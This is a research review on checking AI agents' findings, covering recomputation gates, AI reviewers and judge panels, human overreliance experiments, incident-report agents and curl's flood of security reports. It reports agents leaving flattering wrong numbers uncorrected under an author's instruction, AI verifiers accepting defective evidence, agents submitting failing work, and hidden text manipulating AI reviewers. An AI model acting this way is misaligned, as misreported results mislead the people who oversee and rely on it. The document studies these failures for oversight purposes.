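| Automatic message after each edit | 137 | 0 | 8.7 |
| Gate that refuses edits with a failing number | 138 | 0 | 19.9 |
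| Program fills in the number from the recipe | 138 | 0 | 7.8 |

The optional check was hardly better than none, even though the agent had the same program and instructions as in the automatic arrangements. The placebo gate rejected edits about as often as the real one but checked nothing. Most of the errors remained, so the real gate's success didn't come merely from making the agent slow down and look again. The agent also took more than twice as many turns with the real gate as with the automatic message, for the same result.

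Nguyen and Bagci also tested whether an agent would resist correction more when given a reason to keep a flattering number. They repeated three of the arrangements with a note in which the paper's lead author told the agent to keep every result about the paper's own method at least as favourable as it was. With the automatic message or the gate, the agent still corrected all 96 flattering errors and never rewrote a recipe to fit a wrong number. With the optional check, it corrected 53. One sentence in a prompt is a weak incentive, though, and a model whose training rewarded it for good-looking results might behave differently.

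The effect of the optional check depended on the model. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven errors uncorrected and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 left none, but both took five to six times as many turns as Sonnet. Nobody tested these two without a check, so they may have found the errors because they worked longer, not because of the check. With the automatic message, none of the three models left any errors uncorrected.

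These tests favour PaperAnchor, because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe. The rules also led the agent to add fewer new numbers, 10 to 13 per paper instead of about 31. Nguyen and Bagci consider this a good trade-off for a results section, but some of the omitted numbers could have been useful.

An automatic check can also stop working without anyone noticing. In early versions, the program sometimes timed out and did nothing, which looked the same as a pass. At other times the agent edited the paper through the command line, which the program didn't monitor. A reviewer who relies on an automatic check should therefore record each run and treat a missing record as a failure.

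### Recomputing compared with an audit

Planted errors are useful for comparing arrangements, but agents may make different errors on their own. Nguyen and Bagci let agents revise papers from ten repositories and drew a random sample of 300 from the 1,192 numbers the agents had added or changed. Sonnet and Opus each audited all 300 from the raw data, without seeing the recipes. The two models agreed that 13 were wrong and 193 were correct. Two people then recalculated 122 of the 300 by hand and found 16 errors, including two that both models had accepted.

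The table compares several checkers on this sample. In the rows marked "matched", the auditing model gave each number a probability of being wrong, and Nguyen and Bagci set the cutoff so that the model flagged no more correct numbers than recomputing did.

| Checker | Errors caught, of the 13 both models found | Correct numbers flagged, of 193 | Errors caught, of the 16 people found |
|---|---|---|---|
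| Search for a matching stored value | 1 | 22 | 3 |
| Recomputing from the agent's recipe | 12 | 24 | 14 |
| Sonnet audit that lists errors | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sonnet audit, matched | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| Opus audit, matched | 11 | 16 | 12 |
| Recomputing or matched Opus audit | 13 | 36 | 16 |

Recomputing did far better than the Sonnet audit and a little better than the Opus audit. The size of the gap depends on whose labels are treated as correct. The first of the two people had accepted written entries in a results file as evidence. With only that person's labels, recomputing caught 11 of 13 errors and the plain Sonnet audit caught 2.

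Recomputing and the Opus audit missed different errors. Recomputing missed two wrong numbers whose recipes calculated a similar but wrong quantity. In one, the recipe counted 14 data series where the sentence referred to 12 distinct ones. Opus skipped some numbers and missed rounding errors. For example, it gave only a 5% chance of error to a change of −3.05 that the paper printed as −3.0. Together the two methods caught all 16 errors but raised more false alarms.

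An auditor who reads the agent's recipe can adopt the agent's misunderstanding. In an earlier round, Nguyen and Bagci let the auditing model see the recipes, and it reported 40 errors. When a model audited the same numbers again without the recipes, it disagreed about 17 of them. In about ten of those, the first auditor had followed a recipe that calculated a slightly different quantity. So if the shop's engineer asks a colleague for a second opinion on the failure rates, she should give him the claim and the logs, and show him the agent's query only after he has an answer.

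### AI systems as reviewers

In many automated workflows, a second language model reviews the first one's work and gives it a score. To test how well such scores reflect wrong numbers, Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper, then had the three Claude models review the altered papers.

Over 90% of these reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores fell by only 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100. Two reviews of the same unchanged paper differed by 2 to 4.8 points on average. Haiku's scores stayed the same even when the experiments and all the tables were missing.

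Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers detected the errors and didn't act on them. That may give the reviewers too much credit, since a model can repeat a wrong number in its summary without detecting the error. In a pilot test that showed the models the original and altered papers side by side, they could detect the errors, preferring the original in 88 to 94% of pairs. But a reviewer of an agent's report rarely has a correct copy to compare it with. Whether or not the AI reviewers detected the errors, a good score from one is weak evidence that the numbers are right, and its written comments are more useful.

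The results were worse when the error was in the evidence itself. Zhang and colleagues took six sound evidence files from their network tests and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, one contained output from a command nobody had asked for, one contained an observation contradicted by a later one, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones every time.

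A short rule-based checker accepted the six valid files and rejected all 24 altered ones. But Zhang and colleagues wrote its rules for exactly these four defects, and it would miss a fifth kind. The two verifiers were small models, and larger ones might do better. Still, the defects were visible in the files, and the verifiers' agreement would have reassured anyone who didn't know that both were wrong. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from the AI verifier in any of their tests. They let it reject evidence but never overrule a rule.

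Models also tend to favour their own output, according to research that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A model that prefers its own work may therefore be choosing the worse version. If the engineer disagrees with the agent's diagnosis, she won't learn much by asking it to choose between her explanation and its own.

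### Nine judges worth two votes

A common remedy is to ask several models and go with the majority. If each judge is right more often than not and their errors are unrelated, a larger panel is more reliable. The benefit shrinks when the judges tend to be wrong about the same things. The number of independent votes that *n* judges are worth is:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if *r* is 0, but as only one vote if *r* is 1, because they then always make the same mistakes.

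*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven companies. On 1,000 questions about which of two answers is better, *r* was 0.440, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.440) = 1.99 votes. Adding judges barely helps, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/*r*. At this correlation, a hundred judges would be worth about 2.2 votes.

Kohli found similar values in a different task, where the judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer for each item was the majority label from a hundred people. The correlation was 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. In two further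 tests of this kind, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent judges, Kohli calculates, this would have happened about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

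The judges may fail together because some questions are harder for all of them, not because they share a particular weakness. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them, and most of the gap remained. But this method wouldn't detect questions that are easy for people and hard for every model. For someone deciding whether to trust a panel, the reason matters less than the fact that the judges fail together. The exact figures may be different for newer models, since all nine models are at least a generation old, and tasks such as diagnosing an outage may produce a different correlation.

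### Searching for errors with several models

Extra models are more useful when they search for possible errors and a person decides which ones are real. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* to check tests for AI agents. Each test contains instructions, a reference solution, a program that scores the agent's answer, and a software environment, and these parts can contradict one another. In one test, the instructions named one data file but the reference solution read a different one. In a second test, the instructions required chemical formulas in a text code but the scoring program looked for drug names. Both errors had passed several rounds of human review, and the people who wrote the tests later confirmed them.

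Tu and colleagues' system, BenchGuard, gives all four parts to a model and asks it to look for contradictions. They compared its findings on 50 bioinformatics tasks with 24 problems that experts had corrected independently. The best single model found 13 of them exactly, and five models together found 20. The whole audit cost less than 15 dollars and took under 12 minutes.

The five models tended to miss the same problems. If each had missed problems independently at its own rate, all five would have missed only about one of the 24, but they all missed four. An additional model could still help by finding one problem the others missed, even if it repeated many of their mistakes. A majority vote would have rejected that finding because the other four models had missed the problem.

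All five models also flagged a problem the experts had missed. One reference solution removed two samples before its analysis, but the instructions didn't mention the removal. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's writer had a good reason for removing them and so didn't think to mention it. People often fail to notice an assumption they share with the author. The experts had corrected an ambiguous use of "frequency ratio" in one of the questions, but none of the models noticed the ambiguity.

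Using more models also means more findings to read. The five models reported 383 in total, many of them duplicates, warnings about minor matters or debatable choices. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort all the findings that matched none of the experts' corrections, and ended up with five clusters of likely errors. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on a set of tests that many people will use, but an engineer in the middle of an outage wouldn't have it.

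### Audits by another model family

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a more ambitious use of a second model, in a system that automatically collects studies of how people and AI work together and combines their results. GPT models screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, read the remaining 2,403 papers, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Claude Fable 5.1 then audited a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

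The first two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The screening model rejected about 84% of the records, so an auditor that rejected every record without reading it would have agreed about 84% of the time. At the next stage, the pipeline rejected about 83% of the papers, and rejecting everything would again have matched the reported agreement. Vaccaro and colleagues explain that Claude's disagreements at this stage came from papers whose full text it couldn't open, so the second figure reflects Claude's access to the papers more than its judgement.

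The third result is stronger, because it is hard to agree on an exact standard deviation without looking it up. But 30 papers are a small sample. Even if nearly one paper in ten contained an extraction error, the auditor would have a 5% chance of seeing none.

Small samples are especially likely to miss studies that the system wrongly excluded. Suppose the screening model wrongly rejected 2% of the 13,092 records it excluded, or about 260 studies. A random sample of 30 excluded records would contain at least one of these less than half the time, while a sample of 200 would contain four on average. Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits and warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they describe this as a sanity check and don't report it as a measure of accuracy.

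### Choosing a rule, a model or a person

A fixed rule is the best choice when someone can describe the error exactly in advance. A program can test whether a number matches its recipe, whether a record came from the right server, and whether it was collected after the last change. Running the program takes almost no compute, and it gives the same answer every time, however confidently a conclusion is explained. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite studies in which people manipulated AI reviewers with text hidden in the document under review. Hidden text wouldn't affect a program that only compares two numbers.

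A second model helps when nobody knows what kind of error to look for, and it does better with access to the evidence. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, automated verifiers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they could read the execution logs, but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. The shop's engineer could give a second agent the logs and ask why payments failed after two o'clock, without mentioning version 12. If it suggests the bank, she can test that new explanation with a query. She learns less if it also identifies version 12 as the cause, because two agents whose errors correlate at 0.44 count as about 1.4 independent votes.

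People are better at judging what a claim means or whether a choice was justified. The models in BenchGuard could detect that the program had dropped two samples, but someone who knows the experiment has to judge whether that was legitimate. Gusev and Bernal Neira also mention agents that reviewed student projects and reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.

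In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. A program can check percentages in a second, so the engineer is more useful deciding whether a "failed payment" should mean a failed attempt or an order that nobody ever paid for.

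## How checkable evidence changes people's trust

A query attached to an incident report is useful only if it changes what the engineer does. She may run it, skip it, or feel reassured just because it is there. Researchers have studied these reactions mostly in simple tasks, such as trivia questions and mazes, and rarely in incident response.

### Trust, reliance and good decisions

Trust is an attitude, in this case the engineer's expectation that the agent's finding is right. She relies on the agent when she accepts the finding and acts on it by returning the shop to version 11. She may do this even if she distrusts the agent, because payments are failing and she has no better idea. She may also trust the agent and still run a query out of habit to check its finding.

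Whether she is right to rely on a finding is a separate matter. Accepting a wrong finding is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. Suppose the shop's engineers review 100 diagnoses, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. At first the agent reports only its conclusions. Later it adds a fluent explanation and a neat list of log lines to each one. These invented counts compare the engineers' decisions before and after the change:

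| | Engineers accept | Engineers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right (70) | 56 → 63 | 14 → 7 (underreliance) |
| Agent is wrong (30) | 9 → 21 (overreliance) | 21 → 9 |

The engineers now accept 84 diagnoses instead of 65, and a survey would probably find that they trust the agent more. But they make the right decision 72 times instead of 77, and they act on more than twice as many wrong diagnoses.

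Accepting findings at the right overall rate isn't enough either. If an engineer accepted 70 of the 100 diagnoses at random, her acceptance rate would match the agent's 70% accuracy, but she would still accept about 21 of the 30 wrong ones.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people use AI advice, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) also distinguish between doubting an answer, trying to check it and finding the error. All 18 studies they list examined reliance, but only six examined checking. When people in the other studies rejected a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they had found the error or simply distrusted the answer.

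### When people bother to check

One explanation for why people skip checks is that they weigh costs against benefits. They check when checking costs less than the error they expect to avoid. A simple version is:

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the finding is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong finding.

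Suppose a wrong diagnosis would cause another 40 minutes of failed payments at the shop. The engineer thinks that three in ten of the agent's diagnoses are wrong and that a query would expose half of those. Checking then saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 minutes of failed payments. It is worth running a prepared query that takes two minutes, but not writing a new one that takes ten.

She has to estimate *p* herself, and the report can influence her estimate. If fluent writing convinces her that the agent is wrong only one time in twenty, the expected saving falls to one minute and she skips even the prepared query. Adding a ready-made query to a report can make people more likely to check because it reduces the effort, but a persuasive explanation can have the opposite effect by making checking seem less necessary.

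Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this account from behavioural economics on AI advice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier experiments had repeatedly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed mental biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected instead that checking the explanations had been about as much work as doing the task.

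In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, usually about 80% accurate, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Whether people saw the route | No clear effect in small and medium mazes, a reduction in large ones |
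| Route drawn on the maze, or written as "left, up, right" | Lower with the drawn route |
| Route turned blue after it crossed a wall | Nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong suggestion |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |

In the bonus experiment, which used large mazes, making the AI's answer easier to check by drawing the route reduced overreliance more than the fiftyfold increase in the bonus did (by 2.47 compared with 0.93 on the statistical model's scale). A fifth experiment measured how much pay people would give up for the AI's route. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

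These mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations, because the drawn route always crossed a wall when the AI was wrong, and anyone can see that error. A wrong diagnosis rarely contains such a visible error. The drawn route is more like a well-made runnable check than like the paragraphs of reasoning in most agent reports.

Later research partly supports the account. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that answers with links to sources take less effort to check, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also found that general warnings, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. This fits the inequality, because knowing where a system tends to fail raises *p* for the answers that deserve more suspicion.

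But people also differ in how willing they are to check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some always checked the chatbot's answers, and others never did. Their existing attitudes, such as prior trust in chatbots, predicted checking better than the properties of the answers did.

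This doesn't refute the cost-benefit account, since people who trust chatbots presumably assume a lower *p*. The experiment also gave participants little reason to change their habits between questions, because all six were short and factual, and participants earned £0.10 for each one they answered. Still, the result suggests that an easier check will mostly help people who are already inclined to use it.

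### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 people hard yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional AI called Theta, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

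The last two columns of this table average the published results for right and wrong answers:

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 4.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.4 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 5.5 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.7 |

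Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones. Confidence rose in every case. People who got both an explanation and sources were the most confident, although they did hardly better than chance.

Accuracy is low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the accuracy in any single row.

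Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source link, and 45 clicked on at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links.

Part of the gap between people who clicked and people who didn't may exist because careful people click more. Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real and tended to be accurate. Some may have opened a page and not found the relevant sentence. In the inequality, *d* was low. A link to a long web page is a weaker check than a query that returns one number.

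Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could have found the error by reading one paragraph. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Most people still missed or ignored the error. They agreed with the contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three questions had this flaw, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

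### Evidence in the same window

People open evidence more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI got wrong. They could click to open two short documents with the evidence in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

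Convenience may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments differed in other ways. Warren and colleagues' participants were fact-checking, which may have encouraged them to look for evidence, and their explanations referred to the documents. Being watched may matter too. In a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who used ChatGPT while thinking aloud for a researcher clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

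Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could often tell them apart. Warren and colleagues can't show how much the documents contributed, because every participant had access to them. The groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation beyond the verdict and a certainty score.

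The type of explanation had no detectable effect on whether people used the verdicts or how confident they were, but it did affect how much evidence they read. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups given explanations. Some people apparently relied on the explanation instead of reading the evidence, though their decisions in this experiment were not measurably worse.

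Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (correlation −0.29), so those who trusted it too much, and most needed to check it, were somewhat less likely to do so.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model.

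The published averages are enough to estimate how many of the wrong facts each group caught. Let *A* be overall accuracy, *R* the share of facts that people accepted, and *i* the share of wrong facts they caught. If exactly 30% of the facts were wrong, then *A* − *R* = 0.6*i* − 0.3, which gives the last column:

| Aid | Trust in the AI (1–7) | Facts accepted | Overall accuracy | Seconds per judgement | Wrong facts caught (estimate) |
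|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 4.1 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 45.8 | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 4.3 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 33.0 | 81% |
| Explanation | 5.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 25.4 | 41% |

Overall accuracy and confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, and confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in each. The explanation group was the fastest and trusted the AI most. It accepted nearly every right fact but missed more than half of the wrong ones. Comparing the groups only on overall accuracy, confidence and speed would miss this weakness. Irons and colleagues found a large gap in catching errors between the explanation group and the full-article group, at 1.18 standard deviations.

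Irons and colleagues designed the explanations to be persuasive. They instructed the model to justify each fact, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain whether it thought the fact was correct. More neutral explanations might do less harm, but a report in which an agent defends its own diagnosis is fairly similar to what these participants saw.

This experiment also can't measure how often people open evidence, because the researchers excluded articles for which a participant had barely used the aid and replaced participants with two or more excluded articles. The results therefore describe people who looked at what they were given. In everyday use, a larger share of people would accept the fact without opening anything.

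Together, the experiments suggest that reading raw evidence helps people reject wrong answers, and that explanations do the most harm when people read them instead of the evidence. For the shop, this means showing the failure rates for versions 11 and 12, and the query that produced them, above the agent's explanation.

### Engineers and an agent's diagnosis

These participants all judged a single answer, not the result of an agent's investigation over many steps. They usually didn't care about the subject, and a mistake cost them at most a small bonus. An engineer on duty knows her system, has to deal with the outcome, and often has less time.

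The closest evidence comes from *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026). The ARGUS agent investigates Kubernetes failures with read-only tools and posts its report in the chat channel where engineers handle the incident. Each report lists the evidence, labeled with its source, and then recommends fixes.

Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test system and ran the agent once on each. They report that it named the right root cause every time, but after an experienced engineer reviewed the diagnoses, they rated two of the ten as only partly correct. The recommended fixes were weaker, and two of the ten sets were not concrete enough to carry out. One was a list of vague connection checks, and the other included a command that could not have found the missing software because it was for the wrong image registry.

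They then showed a selection of the reports to six engineers at the company where they had developed the tool. All six used the diagnosis to form their first theory of the failure but doubted the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it".

The evidence list may explain the difference, since the agent supported its diagnosis with logs and readings but could not show in advance that a fix would work. Another possible explanation is the cost-benefit account. A wrong theory wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time, while a wrong command can make the failure worse, so the fixes deserve more suspicion even if they are as reliable as the diagnoses. The interviews are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the fixes were in fact less reliable.

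The engineers disagreed about the report's confidence label, which ranges from "very low" to "very high". Two found it useful, and three ignored it or considered it harmful. One worried that a high rating early in an incident would mislead the team. A program calculates the label from the share of tool calls that succeeded and the number of background sources the agent had, such as similar past incidents, so it doesn't measure whether the diagnosis is right.

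Applying the published rule to the ten test cases supports the sceptics. Both partly correct diagnoses qualify for the "very high" label because every tool call succeeded. The three cases that qualify only for "high" all had fully correct diagnoses. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but in these cases the label would have misled an engineer who read it as the chance of a correct diagnosis.

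Six interviews are good for finding out what people worry about and why, but they are poor evidence of how common a worry is. Even in a random sample, a view held by only 61% of engineers would come up in all six interviews about 5% of the time. This sample wasn't random, since the engineers came from one team and the researchers chose them for their varied experience. The engineers may also have been polite about a tool their own company helped develop, although they criticised it freely.

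The bigger gap is that nobody tested whether the engineers would trust a plainly wrong diagnosis. The reports they saw came from tests in which the agent had found all or most of the cause. Trusting those diagnoses was reasonable, so an engineer who checked carefully would have given the same answers as one who accepted everything. To tell them apart, researchers would have to include some wrong reports and record which evidence the engineers opened.

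One engineer described a real incident in which the agent's answer was incomplete. The agent correctly reported that the system couldn't fetch a software image, but it missed the underlying cause, a clean-up rule that had deleted the image. It couldn't see the rule because it had no access to the service involved. Nothing in the report revealed this gap, and checking the listed evidence would have confirmed every line of the report.

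The other evidence from working engineers is feedback on Log-Insight from Huawei's operators. So the support for the claim that checkable evidence improves decisions comes from controlled experiments with simple questions, while the findings on agents are engineers' reports of their own trust.

### Does a check earn trust if nobody runs it?

Some people argue that a runnable check is valuable even if the engineer never runs it. An author who attaches one risks being caught in an error, because any reader could run it. Readers can therefore trust the finding more, just as shoppers may trust a seller who offers refunds even if they never ask for one.

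The argument works best when there are many readers. Suppose each reader has a 26% chance of running the check, about the rate at which people clicked on sources in Kim and colleagues' online experiment. With ten independent readers, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.74^10, or about 95%, so someone will probably check a false claim in a public vulnerability report. If an incident report has only one reader, the chance is 26%, and a team of ten may do no better if everyone assumes a colleague has already looked.

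Being shown wrong also has to matter to the author. A researcher who publishes a false result can lose her reputation, but an agent has no comparable stake unless its developers trained it to avoid failed checks. Agents readily submit faulty work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports that across repeated trials on coding tasks, one model submitted work every time, but an external test accepted only 44% of it. In the experiment with planted errors in research papers, giving the agent an optional check hardly improved its corrections.

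An attached check can be informative even before anyone runs it, if agents attach checks more often to right findings than to wrong ones. Suppose 70% of findings are right, and an agent writes a working check for 90% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. A finding with a check is then right 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.135) = 82% of the time. If the team requires a check with every report and the agent always supplies one, the figure falls back to 70%, because having a check no longer distinguishes right findings from wrong ones. The requirement makes findings easier to test, but readers benefit only once somebody runs the checks.

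One objection to offering checkable evidence is that it can raise people's trust even when they don't check it, which would benefit an unreliable agent. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to a wrong answer raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although most never clicked on the sources. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

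Yet in the same experiment, unopened links did not appear to make decisions worse. When Theta was wrong, people who ignored their links were right 24.2% of the time, against 19.5% for people without links, a difference small enough to be chance. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, so the experiment did not test fake or irrelevant sources. Kim and colleagues suspect that such sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

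The argument from exposure therefore justifies some extra trust in a public claim that many people have reason to test and whose author would suffer from being wrong, but very little in an agent's private report to one engineer. If the shop wants her to trust the query about versions 11 and 12, the report should list who or what last ran it, when, and with what result, or state plainly that nobody has run it.

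## How much work checking puts on reviewers

The shop's engineer handles one report at a time, but the maintainers of widely used software may get one every day from strangers. They have to spend time on each report before they know whether it is worth their attention. Their records of security reports show how much work it takes to review findings at that rate.

### The cost of one confirmed finding

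Suppose a reviewer spends *T* minutes on each report, and a share *v* of the reports is valid. On average she reads 1/*v* reports to find a valid one, so:

reviewing time per confirmed finding = *T* / *v*

If reviewing a report takes 60 minutes and 15% of reports are valid, reviewers spend an average of 400 minutes per confirmed finding. If the valid share falls to 5%, they spend 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, although each report still takes 60 minutes.

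Now suppose every report comes with a runnable check that takes five minutes and fails for every false report. If 5% of reports are valid, the reviewer runs 20 checks (100 minutes) and reads the one report that passes (60 minutes), for a total of 160 minutes.

Real checks are less tidy. Some false reports pass, because the demonstration proves something other than the claim. Some valid ones fail, for instance because the check needs software the reviewer doesn't have. If *c* is the time the check takes, *f* the share of false reports that pass and *s* the share of valid reports that pass, the formula becomes:

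time per confirmed finding = [*c* + *T*(*vs* + (1 − *v*)*f*)] / (*vs*)

With the same 60 minutes, five minutes and 5% valid, it gives:

| False reports that pass | Valid reports that pass | Minutes per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 1,200 |
| 0% | 100% | 160 |
| 20% | 100% | 388 |
| 20% | 90% | 424 |
| 50% | 100% | 730 |
| 95% | 100% | 1,243 |

Even a rough, quick check is worth having. One that lets through a fifth of the false reports still cuts the time spent by two thirds. If nearly every report passes, the check takes more time than it saves. In the row with 90%, the reviewer also never sees one in ten of the real flaws, a loss not included in the minutes.

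### Curl's bug bounty

Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, has written about its security reports on his blog for years. In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. It paid over 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, an average of roughly 1,150 dollars each.

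During 2025 the project received more and more junk, much of it written with AI. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* that nine reports arrived in the last week of December and the team confirmed one. Some of the others took a long time to debunk, and one report was 736 lines long.

Stenberg first tried to change how reporters behaved. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form asking whether they had used AI. Reporters admitted it in three or four cases, then stopped. He banned offenders, but anyone could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

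The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne but still offered no rewards.

### From worthless reports to valid ones

By April, junk reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) put the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024, before AI reports became dominant. Many of the other reports described real bugs that were not security problems. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

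Ending the rewards may have driven some people away, but it can't explain the whole change. When Stenberg informally asked other maintainers, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had noticed the same trend. Curl's decision could not have improved the reports those projects received, so better AI tools probably mattered more.

In the simple model, if 15% of reports are valid, the checking time per confirmed finding falls back to 400 minutes. The total workload still doubles if the number of reports doubles. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, who typically works 50 hours a week, was spending almost all his days on these reports, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

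The maintainers then stopped handling vulnerability reports for the month of July. One person emailed Stenberg a report anyway, and he ignored it. No emergency followed, though Stenberg notes that nobody yet knows whether attackers gained anything from the pause. The maintainers spent the month on features and documentation they had been neglecting.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. More serious flaws are still reported privately. Stenberg admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report, and that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. He sees no way to avoid this extra risk, which applies only to the less severe flaws.

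In April he had expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November, according to Stenberg, the project had confirmed 81.

### Forty-five reports with demonstrations

On 5 November the curl team received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. They came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers have signed up. Each report included a reproducer, and many also proposed a repair. After several days of work, Stenberg and his colleagues had reached these verdicts:

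| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one urged curl to replace correct code with a version that would have created the very vulnerability the report warned about.

If the maintainers had rejected every report whose demonstration failed to show a real problem, they would have removed at most four of the 45, because the other 41 described real defects. A reproducer can show that curl does something unexpected, but not whether this could hurt anyone. Many recent reports to curl depend on combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use, and someone who knows how people use curl has to judge how likely each combination is.

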